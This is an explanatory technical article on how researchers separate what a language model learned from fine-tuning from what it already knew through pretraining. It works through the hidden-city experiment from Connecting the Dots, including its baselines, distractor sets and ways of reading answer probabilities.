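# Controlling for pretraining knowledge in tests of what a language model learned from fine-tuning

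## What a correct answer after fine-tuning can and cannot show

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it at length on very large amounts of text, which is called pretraining, and then train it more briefly on smaller, chosen datasets, which is called fine-tuning. To test what a model learns from fine-tuning, researchers train it on some documents, ask it questions that those documents should help it answer, and treat the score as a measure of what it learned. But pretraining has already given the model a great deal of knowledge. A correct answer may come from the new documents, from a fact the model could already recall, or from a preference for famous names that happens to favor the correct answer. Controlling for pretraining knowledge means designing the experiment so that these sources produce different scores.

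### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the probability of an answer

A language model is a network of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are set by numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, pretraining exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning changes the same weights with far less data, and an experiment may need only a few thousand short documents.

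In these experiments, pretraining knowledge is whatever the model could recall or guess before the fine-tuning under study began, including anything it learned when its developer fine-tuned it into a chatbot. The "untrained model" is the model before the fine-tuning under study. The name is a little misleading, since it has already been through all of pretraining.

A model has no single answer to a question. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software then draws a token from that distribution. For an answer of several tokens the probabilities multiply:

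$$P(\text{São Paulo} \mid q) = P(\text{São} \mid q) \times P(\text{Paulo} \mid q, \text{São})$$

where $q$ is the question. When the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice question, researchers can often read its probability straight from the model's output. For open questions they usually sample many replies and count. One right reply is weak evidence either way, because a model that puts 10% on "Paris" will still answer "Paris" one time in ten. The probability a model gives an answer before it has any evidence from the fine-tuning data is its prior for that answer.

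### Out-of-context reasoning

Many of the experiments concern out-of-context reasoning, which means using information from training documents to answer a question when none of those documents is in the prompt. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) gave an early definition and a test in *Taken out of context*. They fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, on descriptions of fictitious chatbots. One document might state that the company Latent AI makes a chatbot named Pangolin, and another that Pangolin answers in German. The test prompt asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather, without mentioning Pangolin or German. A reply in German counted as success. The model had to reply without first writing out its reasoning (a chain of thought).

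The definition applies only if the model would not have guessed the same answer without the document or another document with the same information, a condition Berglund and colleagues put in a footnote. Their experiment easily met this condition, since few models reply in German to an English question about the weather, and GPT-3 without the fine-tuning scored 2% across the chatbot tasks.

The footnote's condition became much harder to meet a year later, when Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, studied cases where no document states the fact. They generate training documents that each give partial evidence about a hidden fact $z$, then ask questions in a different form that the model can answer well only if it has worked out $z$. In their best-known task, the documents give distances between "City 50337" and known cities, and the hidden fact is that City 50337 is Paris.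 The condition is now the main problem, because "Paris" is a very likely reply to any question about an unnamed city.

### Rival explanations of a right answer

If the fine-tuned model answers "Paris", it may have combined the distances to work out the place, as the researchers hope, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

If a question concerns a real fact, such as the capital of France, the model may answer correctly because it already knew the fact before fine-tuning. Replacing "Paris" with a random label such as "City 50337" rules this out, because no pretraining document links that label to Paris. Experiments that use the real names of people and places don't have this protection.

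Another is a prior for popular answers. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, kept questions and right answers fixed and varied only the popularity of the wrong options, measured by Wikipedia page views. On one question set, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% when the wrong options were drawn at random, 58.7% when all three were more popular than the right answer, and 67.3% when all three were less popular. Smaller open models were less regular. Llama-3-8B scored 44.9%, 45.5% and 44.9% in the same three conditions, but 40.3% when one very popular wrong option appeared with two moderately popular ones. (The paper also reports that, on questions the models could answer without options, 99.8% of errors in the all-popular condition went to an option more popular than the right answer. Every wrong option in that condition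 was more popular by design, so the figure is uninformative.) Popular wrong options can therefore lower accuracy, but the size of the effect depends on the model and on which wrong options appear together.

This prior probably comes from the pretraining text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two OLMo models' judgements of how popular something is are more closely related to how often it appears in their pretraining text than to its popularity on Wikipedia.

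A strong prior can also hide what a model learned from fine-tuning. When the hidden city was Ankara, Treutlein and colleagues found that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models favoured Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. A wrong answer in this case does not show that the model learned nothing about the location.

The remaining alternative explanation for a correct answer is that the model learned from the new data only which words go together. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on plain statements of invented facts, for example that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. Llama 3 8B then answered 100% of direct questions correctly, but only 38.8% of questions that needed two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria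 is famous for. The fine-tuned models also gave the right name nearly the same probability after "is not" as after "is". After training on passages that only implied each fact, the same Llama model scored 92.5% on the two-step questions. A model can therefore answer every direct question correctly and still have very little usable knowledge, even when the facts are invented and neither recall nor fame can help.

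### Why experimenters leave pretraining knowledge in place

Most of these experiments can't use a model with no pretraining knowledge of the subject, because the inference they test depends on that knowledge. A model can infer "Paris" from a list of distances only if it has already learned where Paris and the other cities are. Treutlein and colleagues include in their definition that the test questions require skills and knowledge from pretraining. The control only needs to ensure that this knowledge can't produce the answer without the fine-tuning data.

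Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, do this unusually cleanly. They take a relation the model already knows, such as the continent of each place, and randomly assign each continent a label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tune the model on the labels of some places, framed as details from a novel, without mentioning continents. Then they test it on held-out places, for example by checking whether a model that has seen "crab" paired with Paris also gives "crab" for Munich. The model can do so reliably only by using what it already knows about Munich, but it must also have learned the new labels from fine-tuning, because they were chosen at random.

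The same experiments show that recall alone does not make a fact useful for new learning. Across eleven models and 70 relations, the researchers measured how well a linear classifier could read the original answer from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. Within each model, this measure correlated with success on held-out items at 0.87 to 0.92, and still at 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could recall the original relation, how large the relation was and how often its subjects appeared in pretraining text. A low score is therefore also ambiguous, because the model may have learned the training items perfectly and been able to state the relevant background fact, but failed to connect the two.

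### The ideal comparison

What would settle whether the fine-tuning data produced the answer? Train the model twice from the same starting weights. In one run the data imply $z$ (Paris). In the other the data are the same in number, wording and order, but they imply a different answer $z'$ (say, Tokyo). Ask both models the same question $q$ about the same label, and compare the probability of $z$:

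$$\Delta(z) = P(z \mid q, M_{D(z)}) - P(z \mid q, M_{D(z')})$$

$M_{D(z)}$ is the model after training on data that imply $z$, and $M_{D(z')}$ is the model after otherwise identical training on data that imply $z'$. Both started with the same knowledge of geography and the same bias toward answering "Paris", so these cancel when the two models are compared. The general effects of fine-tuning also cancel. For example, thousands of training steps on questions about coded cities make a model more likely to answer such questions, whatever the data imply. The comparison model should therefore be fine-tuned too, and the model before fine-tuning is only a partial substitute.

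Research on memorisation has used a similar subtraction for years. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) define the memorisation of a text as models' average accuracy on it after training with the text, minus their average accuracy after training without it. They trained 400 models for each of three datasets, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and about 300 had not. Boilerplate notices about stock options scored around 0.04, because models that had never seen a particular notice predicted it almost as well as those that had. An unusual announcement in capital letters scored 0.65. Both kinds of text would have seemed memorised if judged only by the accuracy of models trained on them.

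Four hundred models is a lot to train, but *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy and memorisation, notes that a single pair gives an unbiased estimate of the same quantity under random assignment. That estimate is noisy because it includes all the randomness of one split and two training runs.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, ran almost exactly this comparison, in pretraining and at small scale. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a small older model, in matched sets. Within each set, the training text differed in one row of one batch. Fifty steps after that row, models that had seen a given passage predicted it better than matched models that had seen a different one. The gap was about 0.04 nats of cross-entropy, or roughly 4% more probability per token, and it appeared in all eight sets. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect it. Even an ideal comparison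 can therefore miss learning if it is made too late. Fine-tuning experiments are less likely to have this problem because they repeat their evidence many times and usually test right after training.

The subtraction does not rule out surface text matching. A model that has only learned to link two words has still changed because of the data, so $\Delta$ will be positive. Only the choice of training text and test questions can address this alternative explanation.

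### What baselines stand in for

Nobody can observe the second probability in the formula for any one trained model, because it concerns how that model would have answered if its data had implied something else. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about memorisation and uses the standard remedy from econometrics, which is to estimate the missing quantity from a comparable group. A baseline in a fine-tuning experiment is such an estimate, so its accuracy depends on how comparable the group is.

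The crudest baseline is chance, or $1/k$ for a question with $k$ options. It assumes that the model has no preference among the options, which is false when one of them is a popular answer.

The untrained-model baseline uses $P(z \mid q, M_0)$ in the second position, where $M_0$ is the model before fine-tuning. This captures the prior as long as the model answers, but chat models often refuse to name a city that was not in their training data. These refusals make the baseline too low and the apparent learning too high.

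The shuffled-question baseline keeps the fine-tuned model but changes the question, measuring how often the model answers "Paris" to questions about *other* hidden cities, whose data imply other answers. It needs no extra training run, and it reflects any general habits the fine-tuning created. It assumes that the labels were interchangeable before training, which is safe for random numbers but not for real names. Lesci and colleagues describe the usual correction, difference-in-differences, which subtracts each group's score before training from its score afterwards and compares the changes. This method assumes only that the two groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without the training.

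The shuffled-question baseline can also be too strict. A model might learn which five cities are in the data but not which label belongs to which city. It would then answer "Paris" 20% of the time to every question, and subtracting the baseline would give zero even though the model had learned something from the data.

Matched training arms, which are runs that differ only in the fact being tested, supply the second probability directly. They require at least one more run, and several more to distinguish the result from noise.

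Suppose a fine-tuned model answers "Paris" to 56% of questions about the label whose data imply Paris. If it also answers "Paris" to 50% of questions about the other labels, only 6 percentage points are evidence of learning, because most of the score comes from a general tendency to answer "Paris". If it answers "Paris" to only 5% of questions about the other labels, 51 points are evidence of learning, so the 56% alone doesn't show how much the model learned from fine-tuning.

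Sampling error could also explain the gap in the first case. If each percentage came from 100 sampled replies, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so a 6-point gap could easily arise by chance.

Percentage points are also an imperfect unit. Abdallah and colleagues treat popularity as a factor that multiplies the model's belief in each option, and if that is roughly right, odds describe the change better. Going from 50% to 56% multiplies the odds of "Paris" by about 1.3, while going from 90% to 96%, also a 6-point rise, multiplies them by about 2.7. Going from 5% to 56% multiplies them by about 24. A model with a very strong prior has little room to gain points, so a small difference may understate what it learned. This is a good reason to choose hidden facts the model would rarely guess.

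## The hidden-city experiment: training only on distant places

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) includes a city-guessing task called Locations. The task used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have surpassed, so its scores are out of date. Its training data are still worth studying because almost every choice in their design blocks some way of using pretraining knowledge to reach the right answer.

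### The training documents

The researchers hid five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They labeled each one "City" followed by a random five-digit number, such as City 50337 for Paris. Each training document is one question and its answer about the distance or compass direction between a hidden city and a known one. For example, one document gives the distance between Santiago and City 50337 as 11,800 km, and another places City 50337 north of Kinshasa.

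For each hidden city, the researchers chose 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away, a minimum called the exclusion distance. They chose each known city by drawing a country at random and taking its most populous city not yet on the list. For each known city, they then created a distance question and a direction question, each in five phrasings. A few more documents compare the hidden cities with one another or contain questions about how far a hidden city is from itself.

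| Compared with | Places | Question types | Phrasings | Documents per hidden city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cities | 500 | 2 | 5 | 5,000 |
| The other hidden cities | 4 | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| Itself (distance only) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | | | 5,045 |

The training set contains 25,225 documents about five hidden cities. The model was trained on each document once, in batches of 32, for about 790 weight updates. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 ten times and GPT-4 five times, changing the labels, known cities and phrasings for each run.

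The distances in the documents are deliberately imprecise. The researchers took the true distance, added a random amount between −200 and +200 km, converted the result to miles half the time, and rounded to the nearest hundred. Paris is about 11,650 km from Santiago, so the document that gives 11,800 km is off by about 150 km.

### What each choice blocks

Random labels prevent direct recall, but one could still hint at a place by chance, because five-digit numbers are also postal codes in France and the United States (75001 is in central Paris, 10001 in Manhattan). Drawing new labels for each run helps keep one such label from affecting every run.

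The exclusion distance keeps the model from identifying the city from a single nearby place. If a document put City 50337 a few kilometers from Versailles, that document alone would be enough, because pretrained models already associate cities with their neighbours. In *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023) had Meta's LLaMA 13B complete sentence openings such as "Albany, New York is near". The model named places closer to the starting city than it did when the opening ended in "and" instead of "is near".

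Adding noise to the distances and rounding them keeps a model from identifying a city by matching an exact figure it has memorised. Distances between large cities appear in many tables and travel pages, so a model that had memorised "11,649 km" next to Paris and Santiago could match the number and fill in the name. The researchers could fine-tune the OpenAI models only through the company's interface and had no access to the pretraining text, so they couldn't check which figures the models had seen. Noise stops only exact matches. A model that knows Paris is around 11,600 km from Santiago can still use that, as it should, because the task depends on such background knowledge. The paper gives no reason for mixing kilometers and miles, but this probably also makes exact matching harder, since 11,800 km also appears as 7,300 miles.

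The researchers drew countries before cities because their source list, a database of places with more than 500 inhabitants, has far more towns for some countries than for others. They worried that a plain random draw would bias the model in unpredictable ways. For instance, a hidden city that appeared mostly alongside American towns might become associated with America. They also took the largest cities first, so the model can probably locate most of them. They used five phrasings so that what the model learned wouldn't be tied to one sentence template.

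The exclusion rule applies to each hidden city separately, so Paris can still appear in the documents about Tokyo. As the most populous city in France, it would be chosen first whenever the draw landed on that country. Fine-tuning may therefore make the model slightly more likely to name Paris in general, along with several hundred other cities. A baseline can measure this effect, although the training data can't correct for it.

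One more rival explanation concerns when the inference happens. Perhaps the model merely memorises the documents and works out the city only when someone asks. To check, the researchers put up to 200 of the documents into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model without the fine-tuning and asked the same questions, with no chain of thought. It did no better than the baseline. A model that can't find the city with the documents in front of it is unlikely to manage it from memorised copies, so the fine-tuned models probably learned the locations during training. The later GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 with documents in the prompt, but still worse than fine-tuning. (The researchers made no special effort to get the best out of this method.)

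### How distances fix a place

Do documents about places thousands of kilometers away contain enough information to find a city?

The hidden city, Paris, is about 11,650 km from Santiago, so that distance alone places it somewhere on a circle of that radius around Santiago. Paris is also about 16,960 km from Sydney, which places it on a second circle. The two circles cross at only two points, one in Paris and one in the Atlantic west of Scotland. The distance to Kinshasa rules out the second point, which is about 7,300 km from Kinshasa, while Paris is about 6,050 km away. Three well-chosen distances are therefore enough to locate the city, given exact figures and a perfect map.

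Noise turns each circle into a band. For an answer in kilometers, the noise can be up to 200 km either way and rounding adds up to 50, so the band is about 500 km wide. Many bands together still give a precise answer. Write each stated distance as

$$d_i = D(x, c_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $x$ is the hidden city's position, $c_i$ is the position of the $i$-th known city, $D$ is the true distance between them and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error from noise and rounding. The standard deviation of this error, $\sigma$, is about 120 km.

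Suppose a solver's guess for $x$ is 50 km too close to Santiago. The distance to Santiago then comes out 50 km too short. If the guess is 50 km off at right angles to that direction, the distance to Santiago hardly changes. Each document therefore tests the guess along one line only. If the $n$ known cities lie in evenly spread directions, they are worth about $n/2$ measurements of the north–south position and $n/2$ of the east–west position. Averaging shrinks the error in each, and together they give

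$$\text{typical location error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With three distances this is about 140 km, and with 500 it is about 11 km, roughly the width of Paris inside its ring road. The direction questions add further information.

The formula doesn't contain the distance to the known cities. The noise is at most 200 km whether the true distance is 300 km or 15,000 km, so a document about Santiago narrows down the position of Paris as well as one about Brussels would. Excluding nearby cities can therefore remove the nearest-neighbour shortcut while losing almost no information. If the noise had been a percentage of the distance, nearby cities would have been the most informative, and excluding them would have lost much more. The directions of the known cities matter more than how far away they are. If they all lay along one line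 through Paris, the distances would give very little information about its position to either side of that line, but drawing cities from every country makes this unlikely.

The calculation so far assumes a solver with a perfect map, which language models of that period did not have. Bhandari and colleagues asked several open models for the coordinates of 3,527 cities with more than 100,000 people. LLaMA 13B answered for 89% of them and was off by 864 km on average. A slightly different prompt reduced the average error to 386 km, but the model answered for only 31% of the cities, presumably the ones it knew best. OPT 13B, another Meta model of the same size, was off by more than 2,400 km.

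Errors like these strengthen the case for using hundreds of known cities. If a model misplaces each known city by 864 km on average, in random directions, $\sigma$ rises to about 700 km. The hidden city's position would then be uncertain by some 800 km with three distances, and by about 60 km with 500. The 60 km figure is optimistic, because a model's errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that places all of South America too far east makes the same mistake for every city there, so adding more South American cities doesn't help.

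These figures describe what a good solver could extract. Fine-tuning only adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts the stated distances and directions, without performing the solver's calculation directly. The experiment was meant to find out whether this leads the model to treat City 50337 as Paris.

### The distance tests

After training, the researchers asked each model for distances to cities that its documents had not mentioned. There were 500 questions about cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden city and 500 about closer ones. Five more asked for the distance between a hidden city's label and its real name, where the right answer is zero. The predicted distance for each question was the median of the valid answers among 100 samples, and each model's score was its median error over all the questions in a group. (The models got every direction question right, so the researchers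 concentrated on distances.)

For far cities, the ten GPT-3.5 models had an average error of 283 km. GPT-4 reduced this to about 180 km with the same training data, even though the researchers had tuned the training settings only on GPT-3.5. Both results are good compared with a model with no information about the hidden city's location, which would usually be wrong by well over 1,000 km, but the training data allow much more accurate estimates.

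The distance score also can't show on its own that a model has identified the hidden city as Paris and not London, which is about 345 km away. If the only error were in the hidden city's position, a median distance error of 283 km would correspond to a position about 400 km off, because a displacement changes the distance to a test city by its full length only when that city lies along the direction of the displacement. The models also make errors about the test cities and in the arithmetic, so the true displacement could be much smaller.

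A more basic difficulty with the far cities is that a model can predict their distances from City 50337 without working out where the hidden city is. Suppose the test asks about Cusco, in Peru, and the training documents included Lima. The two are less than 600 km apart, so a model that repeats the figure for Lima will not be badly wrong. Most countries contributed at least one or two cities to the training data, so a model could get by on such interpolation. The exclusion distance does not prevent this, because it removes only the neighbours of the hidden city and not those of the test cities.

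Near cities make a better test because the model can't copy the figure from a nearby city. Every known city in the Paris documents is at least 1,700 km from Brussels, so a model that answers "300 km" for Brussels has almost certainly combined the distant evidence. The GPT-3.5 models did worse on near cities than on far ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on near cities too.

### What failure on near cities means

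A model that gets Brussels wrong may not know where City 50337 is, or it may know but be unable to produce a distance unlike any in its training data. *Connecting the Dots* describes the second explanation as likely, attributing the drop to trouble "outputting out-of-distribution distances".

The training data make this plausible. Of the 12,625 distance documents, all but 25 give a distance of at least 1,800 km or 1,100 miles, and those 25 are questions about a hidden city's distance from itself. A model could easily learn from this that two places with different names are never close together, and apply that rule to Brussels regardless of what else it had learned about City 50337.

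The exclusion distance makes the near-city test worth running, but it also makes failures hard to interpret. If the documents had included nearby cities, the models would have had practice with short distances, but they could then have answered correctly for Brussels by relying on the distance given for a neighbouring town. GPT-4's better result doesn't show why other models failed, since a stronger model might be better at locating the city, at producing unfamiliar numbers, or at both.

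Other designs could separate the two explanations. A researcher could ask which of two nearby cities is closer to City 50337, which needs no numerical answer. Or the documents about Tokyo could include its neighbours while the documents about Paris still left theirs out. The model would then learn to give short distances for one label, and if it still got the distance from Paris to Brussels wrong, that would be better evidence that it had not located Paris. The researchers instead asked about the hidden city's name, country and food, which don't involve distances. These questions have their own problems with wrong options and popular answers.

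It is also unclear whether every later version of the task kept the control. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the task on Google's Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They describe the known city only as "randomly chosen on Earth" and do not mention a minimum distance.

### A helpful prompt and five famous cities

Every training document and every test question came with the same system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question). It introduces a GPS company that "encodes cities around the world with a unique ID" and says that the model has access to the real names. The model was therefore given the fact that City 50337 stands for a real city and only had to work out which one. This is reasonable for a test of whether a model can combine scattered evidence, but it doesn't show that the model noticed on its own that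 its training data hid a fact. Outside an experiment, documents don't usually explain that a code conceals something or what kind of thing it conceals.

The choice of cities is a more serious limitation. The researchers used famous ones because of failures such as Ankara, which the fine-tuned models mistook for Istanbul. The training documents included nearby Turkish cities, so the exclusion distance did not cause this error. The researchers attribute such failures to a strong bias from pretraining but do not report how often they occurred.

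The two cities were also far enough apart to distinguish. Ankara is about 350 km from Istanbul, almost exactly the distance between London and Paris, and the researchers report that the model can distinguish London from Paris. They add that it has trouble distinguishing Paris from a small city in France. The model's success seems to depend on whether the correct city is famous enough compared with its neighbours.

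An ideal reasoner would not make this mistake, even with a strong prior for Istanbul. With a perfect map and noise like that in the main experiment, ten distances in varied directions would typically favor Ankara over Istanbul by more than a million to one, enough to overcome any sensible prior. The fine-tuned model had far more evidence than that, so it was far from weighing the evidence and its prior correctly. It may have learned only a rough region, such as "somewhere in western or central Turkey", and named the best-known city there. Or it may have learned the position well enough to predict distances fairly accurately, and still said "Istanbul" when asked for a name. Asking the same models about distances could help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such results for Ankara.

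The same doubt applies to the correct answers. If a model learns roughly where a city is and then names the most famous city in the area, it will answer "Paris" correctly for Paris and wrongly for a small town nearby. An experiment that hides only famous cities can't detect this error. The model must still have learned the region from the documents, precisely enough to separate London from Paris, but saying it learned that "City 50337 is Paris" may overstate the result.

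Choosing less famous cities, which the model would rarely name, also reduces lucky guesses, but the model's prior against those cities can outweigh the evidence in the training data. The Locations task used cities that the model names readily, so it relied in good part on baselines to rule out lucky guesses.

An invented city would avoid the conflict, because the model would have no real map to recall and no famous place to guess. A researcher could simulate a street plan, train a model on short local descriptions (the bakery is two blocks north of the bank, the bank is one block east of the school) and then ask for the direction from the school to the bakery. No document would mention both places in a question, which would serve the same purpose as the exclusion distance for real cities. The test would still have to account for simple biases, such as a preference for answering "north". It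 would also measure a different ability, since the model would have to build a map from the documents alone, whereas in the Locations task it has to connect a meaningless label to a place it already knows.

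## The hidden-city experiment: wrong options and baselines

The distance questions do not show whether a model has linked City 50337 to Paris or only to north-western Europe. So the researchers also asked for the hidden city's name, its country and a common food there. The GPT-3.5 models gave the right name 56% of the time on average when asked "What city encodes to City 50337?" and the same question about the other four labels, with no answer options.

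That 56% may include cities the models would have named without fine-tuning. To account for this, *Connecting the Dots* repeats the questions as multiple choice, with several sets of distractors (wrong options) that block different kinds of guess, and compares each score with a baseline.

### Wrong options from far to near

Every multiple-choice question has one right answer and four distractors. For the name of City 50337, the researchers used four sets:

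| Distractors | Nearest one to Paris | Location error that still leaves Paris closest |
|---|---|---|
| Other hidden cities: São Paulo, Tokyo, New York, Lagos | Lagos, 4,700 km | up to 2,350 km |
| Most populous cities: Shanghai, Kinshasa, Lagos, Istanbul | Istanbul, 2,250 km | up to 1,100 km |
| Capitals of nearby countries: Amsterdam, Luxembourg, Berlin, London | Luxembourg, 290 km | up to 145 km |
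| Same country: Marseille, Toulouse, Lyon, Nice | Lyon, 390 km | up to 195 km |

The last column gives half the distance from Paris to the nearest distractor. If a model's estimate of the location is off by less than that, Paris is still the closest option.

When the wrong options are the other four hidden cities, a model needs to know little more than the right city's continent, since the five cities lie on five continents. But this set controls very well for a city's fame, because each option is the right answer for one of the five labels. A model that always picks Paris gets one question in five right, the same 20% it would average by guessing blindly.

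The set of most populous cities, which takes only one city per country, guards against a preference for large cities but may not guard against a preference for famous ones. Kinshasa has far more people than Paris, but English text mentions it much less, and Paris may well be the best-known city in the set. The country version controls for fame better because it compares France with China, India, the United States and Indonesia, and a model has read about the United States at least as often as about France.

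Both of these sets also let a model use the training documents to rule out wrong options. The documents about City 50337 probably mention Tokyo, Shanghai, Kinshasa and Istanbul, since each is the largest city in its country and lies outside the exclusion distance. One document places City 50337 north of Kinshasa, so a model can rule out Kinshasa just by learning that the two are different cities. It can reach "Paris" by elimination, with only a vague idea of where City 50337 is. The untrained model can't do this, so comparing the two models would not reveal the shortcut.

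Using nearby capitals as the wrong options prevents the model from taking that route. All four capitals are within 2,000 km of Paris, so the exclusion distance keeps them out of the documents about City 50337, just as it keeps Paris out. The researchers chose capitals because the places closest to a major city are usually small, which would make the right answer too easy to spot. Of the four sets of options, the one for Paris is the best matched, because London is both close and nearly as famous. The set for Lagos is less evenly matched, because the capitals of nearby countries are all smaller and mostly less well known.

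*Connecting the Dots* reports that the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models could identify the right city even among nearby capitals or cities in the same country. If they did so from location alone, they must have placed the cities more precisely than their typical error of 283 km on long distances suggests.

### The country in the middle

For the country question, the researchers tried using the countries closest to the right one as the wrong options. This made the questions too easy, even for a model without the fine-tuning, because models tend strongly to pick the country that the other options surround.

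Suppose the options are France, Belgium, Switzerland, Italy and Spain. Only France borders all the others, so a reader who knows the map can guess that the question-writer started from France. The question itself doesn't help a model that has not seen the training documents, because that model doesn't know which city "City 50337" is.

The researchers instead chose the options by their closeness to Belgium. They used the five countries closest to it by their measure, which are the Netherlands, Luxembourg, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and left Belgium itself out. France is therefore no longer at the center of the options. If anything, Germany is the most central, since it borders three of the other four, so a model that picks the most central country would tend to get the question wrong. The researchers chose the nearby capitals the same way.

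This bias is part of a wider problem with multiple-choice tests. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model scored 51% on MMMU Pro, a set of ten-option questions about images, without seeing the image or the question. Chance would be 10%. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal tests, describes a 2024 experiment in which models saw only the options from three datasets. In 11 of 12 cases, they scored higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer. The experiment found no evidence that memorised questions explained the scores, and the models' preferences for individual options did not fully explain them either.

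The last finding matters for choosing distractors because even five equally famous countries can give the answer away through how they relate to one another. Detecting this requires a model that sees the whole list and has no other information, such as the untrained model here, because checking each option separately will not reveal it.

### Paris against other French cities

The distances in the table suggest that the same-country set is not the hardest. Lyon, for example, is farther from Paris than Luxembourg is. The same-country options are also all in France, so the model no longer has to work out that City 50337 is there.

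The set favors Paris and the other four hidden cities by fame alone. Each is the most populous city in its country, and the distractors are the next most populous. A model that always picks the biggest city would score 100% on this set without any fine-tuning.

To control for prior knowledge, the researchers subtract the model's score on the same questions before fine-tuning. This helps, but if the model already picks Paris 80% of the time, fine-tuning can add at most 20 points. Subtraction also doesn't remove gains that occur without the model learning the city's location. Before fine-tuning, the model may spread its probability over several options because it cannot identify City 50337. After thousands of training examples in which it confidently answers questions about coded cities, it may instead put most of its probability on the most plausible name, which would raise its score for Paris.

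A simple check is to show the fine-tuned model the same French options and ask about City 76881, whose documents imply that it is Tokyo. If the model still picks Paris, it is choosing by fame. A stronger test would hide Lyon or Marseille and keep the same five options, so that the most famous city was a wrong answer. If each of the five French cities were hidden in turn, a model that always picked Paris would again average 20%. The GPT-3.5 models would probably do badly on this test, because they had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

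### Option order and probability scores

An option's position in the list also affects which one a model chooses. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* found a bias against the first position that stayed essentially the same when the researchers replaced the letters with digits or Cyrillic characters. If Paris were always option C, a preference for the third position would look like knowledge of Paris.

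The hidden-city researchers removed this effect by using every possible order. Five options have

$$5! = 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 120$$

orders, and each option appears in each position 24 times. A model that always answers "C" therefore scores exactly 20%. With five hidden cities, each fine-tuned model answered 600 prompts for every set of city or country options.

Those 600 prompts concern only five facts, so they are not 600 independent tests. The researchers therefore calculated error bars from the differences between fine-tuned models. These error bars account for random variation between training runs, but not for the choice of cities, since every run hid the same five.

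The models had to answer with a single letter, and the score was the probability they gave to the right one. If the right answer is Paris and a model puts 45% on its letter and less on each of the others, it scores 0.45. Wang and colleagues, in their later version on an open model, counted an answer as correct when the right token was the most probable, so this answer would score 1. Probabilities show partial learning better, but an average of 50% could mean that the model gives the right letter about 50% for every city, or nearly 100% for some cities and nearly 0% for the rest.

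OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable tokens, and the researchers counted the right letter's probability as zero when it wasn't among them. This can only lower a score, and the effect is small because a token outside the top five has a probability of at most one sixth, and usually far less.

For free-form answers, the researchers sampled 100 replies to each question, discarded refusals and calculated the share that gave the right answer, accepting both "New York" and "New York City". For countries, they asked for the two-letter code, such as FR, because a country's name can be written in many ways.

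### Food as a second step

The food questions ask about something the documents don't mention, even indirectly. To answer "What is a common food enjoyed in City 50337?", a model has to connect the label to France, and France to a French dish, without writing out the intermediate steps.

The researchers had GPT-4 list 20 common foods for each country, and kept only those that GPT-3.5 could match to the right country. This filter rules out ignorance of a food's origin as the cause of a wrong answer, so the model must have failed to identify the hidden city's country or to connect the two facts.

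One set of options has a dish from each hidden city's country: macarons, pepper soup, beijinho (a Brazilian sweet), hamburger and gyoza. The harder set uses dishes from the countries around Belgium, for example boeuf bourguignon against Beef Wellington, kaassoufflé, Butterkuchen and Gromperekichelcher (Luxembourgish potato fritters). The researchers drew three sets of dishes for each hidden city, which makes 1,800 prompts for each kind of distractor.

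When the wrong options were dishes from neighbouring countries, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% if the probability were spread evenly across the options. No option names a city, so the fame of Paris can't directly raise this score. But French cooking is also famous, and GPT-3.5 may well favour boeuf bourguignon even without fine-tuning.

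The 57% isn't directly comparable to the 56% for naming the city freely, because choosing a dish at random would already score 20%. Suppose a model always picks the right dish when it knows the country and chooses at random when it doesn't. It would score 57% if it knew the country about 46% of the time, since $0.46 + 0.54 \times 0.2 \approx 0.57$. The food question is also easier because a model can answer it after working out only that the city is in France.

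The researchers also reversed the question and asked which of five labels is in France. The options were City 50337 and the other four codes, so none was a likelier guess because of its fame or its position on the map. They report that fine-tuned models could pick the right label. This is probably the cleanest test in the experiment for ruling out a preference for popular answers, although a model again needs only enough knowledge to tell five distant places apart.

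### Why there are two baselines

For multiple choice, the baseline is the model's score on the same prompts before fine-tuning. It reflects everything about the options that might already make the model more likely to choose them, including fame, size and a central location on the map.

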